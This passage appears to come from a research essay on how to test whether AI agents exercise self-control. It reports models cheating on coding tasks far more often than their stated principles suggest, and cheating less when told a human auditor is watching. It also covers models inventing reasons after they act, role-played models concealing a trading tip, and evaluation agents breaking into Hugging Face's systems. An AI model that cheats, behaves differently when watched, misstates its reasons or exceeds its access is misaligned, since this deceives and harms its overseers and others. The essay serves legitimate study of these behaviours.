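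This test can also check a model's stated reasons. When written dilemmas asked GPT-5.6 whether it would take a shortcut at work, it never said yes in 200 cases. In 100 of those cases, Ozer and Nti asked it to imagine having human impulses. It gave moral reasons for refusing in 88 of the 100 and never mainly cited the fear of getting caught. But in the coding tasks, its rate of cheating fell from 97% to 75% when the prompt included a note that a human auditor would review every change. DeepSeek and Qwen cited the risk of getting caught more often, yet the note made no clear difference to how often they cheated. This is the opposite of what the models' stated reasons would suggest. However, the comparison was exploratory and drew on different tasks, and GPT-5.6 may have taken the note as a sign of what the user cared about rather than as a threat.

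Researchers can get closer to the mechanism by intervening inside a model. Besides the work on confidence, Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned the board game Othello from transcripts of moves. When researchers changed its internal representation of one square, its next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Agolli proposes two interventions to test whether an agent is dissociated. If it is, changing the internal signal should alter which conclusions it keeps but not which it judges justified, and changing the evaluator's record should alter what it judges justified but not which conclusions it keeps.

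A similar pair of tests could check for self-control. Researchers would strengthen the agent's tendency to take the shortcut and see whether it still resists, perhaps by looking for another way to do so. Then they would weaken its representation of the reason against the shortcut and see whether it takes the shortcut. An agent like B, with its fixed block, would resist both times. The main difficulty is knowing what the researchers have changed. Millière and Buckner report that probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had presumably detected something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

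Finally, researchers can compare what an agent does with what it reports, as long as they consider when it makes the report. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, they named different options on different runs. The earlier conversation was identical in every run, so no particular choice could have existed before he asked. When he told a model at the start that its secret choice was option 8, it later gave that answer with a probability of about 99.9%. Models also explained choices they had only just made. A reason that a model gives after acting may therefore be made up to fit the action, as people's reasons are in some of the experiments Nahmias discusses.

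It is better to ask the agent what it intends before the temptation arrives, and to keep the answer in its record, so that the agent can succeed or fail at doing what it said. But recording an intention may make the agent more likely to keep it, so one should also run the test without asking. A single lapse proves little, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Shkolnikov found that they sometimes gave a false answer even though they assigned the true one a higher probability. Such a lapse is a slip, as in Henden's cappuccino button example, rather than a failure of self-control. Repeating the test or looking at the probabilities would distinguish the two.

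### Whose objective is it?

An agent could pass all these tests while pursuing an objective that is not its own. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They persisted for a long time and adapted when blocked. But as Shkolnikov points out, the prompt had given them their goal, and the surrounding software kept calling the models, returning the results and continuing the task. He argues that training, inputs and some randomness always determine what a model does, so objectives from outside can always explain its behaviour. He knows of no existing experiment that rules out such an explanation.

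Removing the surrounding software would be informative only if the agent then stopped, which would show that its persistence came from the software. If the agent carried on, that could just be because a language model keeps generating text until it produces an end marker.

If an objective had to originate in an agent to be its own, people might have none either, since theirs come from evolution, upbringing and other people. Self-control also doesn't seem to require an original objective. An accountant who is tempted to skip a tedious check but does it because her employer needs accurate figures is exercising self-control, even though her employer set the task. The relevant questions are whether she has adopted the task as something she intends to do and whether she would stop if the figures were no longer needed.

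It is less clear that a language model takes on anything. A novelist can write a character who resists a drink, and the character's restraint is not the novelist's. Likewise, a model playing Alpha may only be writing what that character would do. Shkolnikov found some support for this. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealing it would lose Alpha the money. They seem to have been portraying a ruthless trader rather than trying to maximise Alpha's returns.

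He then tried to separate the model from the character by telling the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that their own performance had a separate score, and he made the two conflict. The models' own score had the larger effect, about 6 points versus 1 in one model and 11 versus 3 in the other. The result was exploratory, and the two stakes weren't equally large. The score was also just another line in the prompt, so the models may have been playing a second character who cares about its score.
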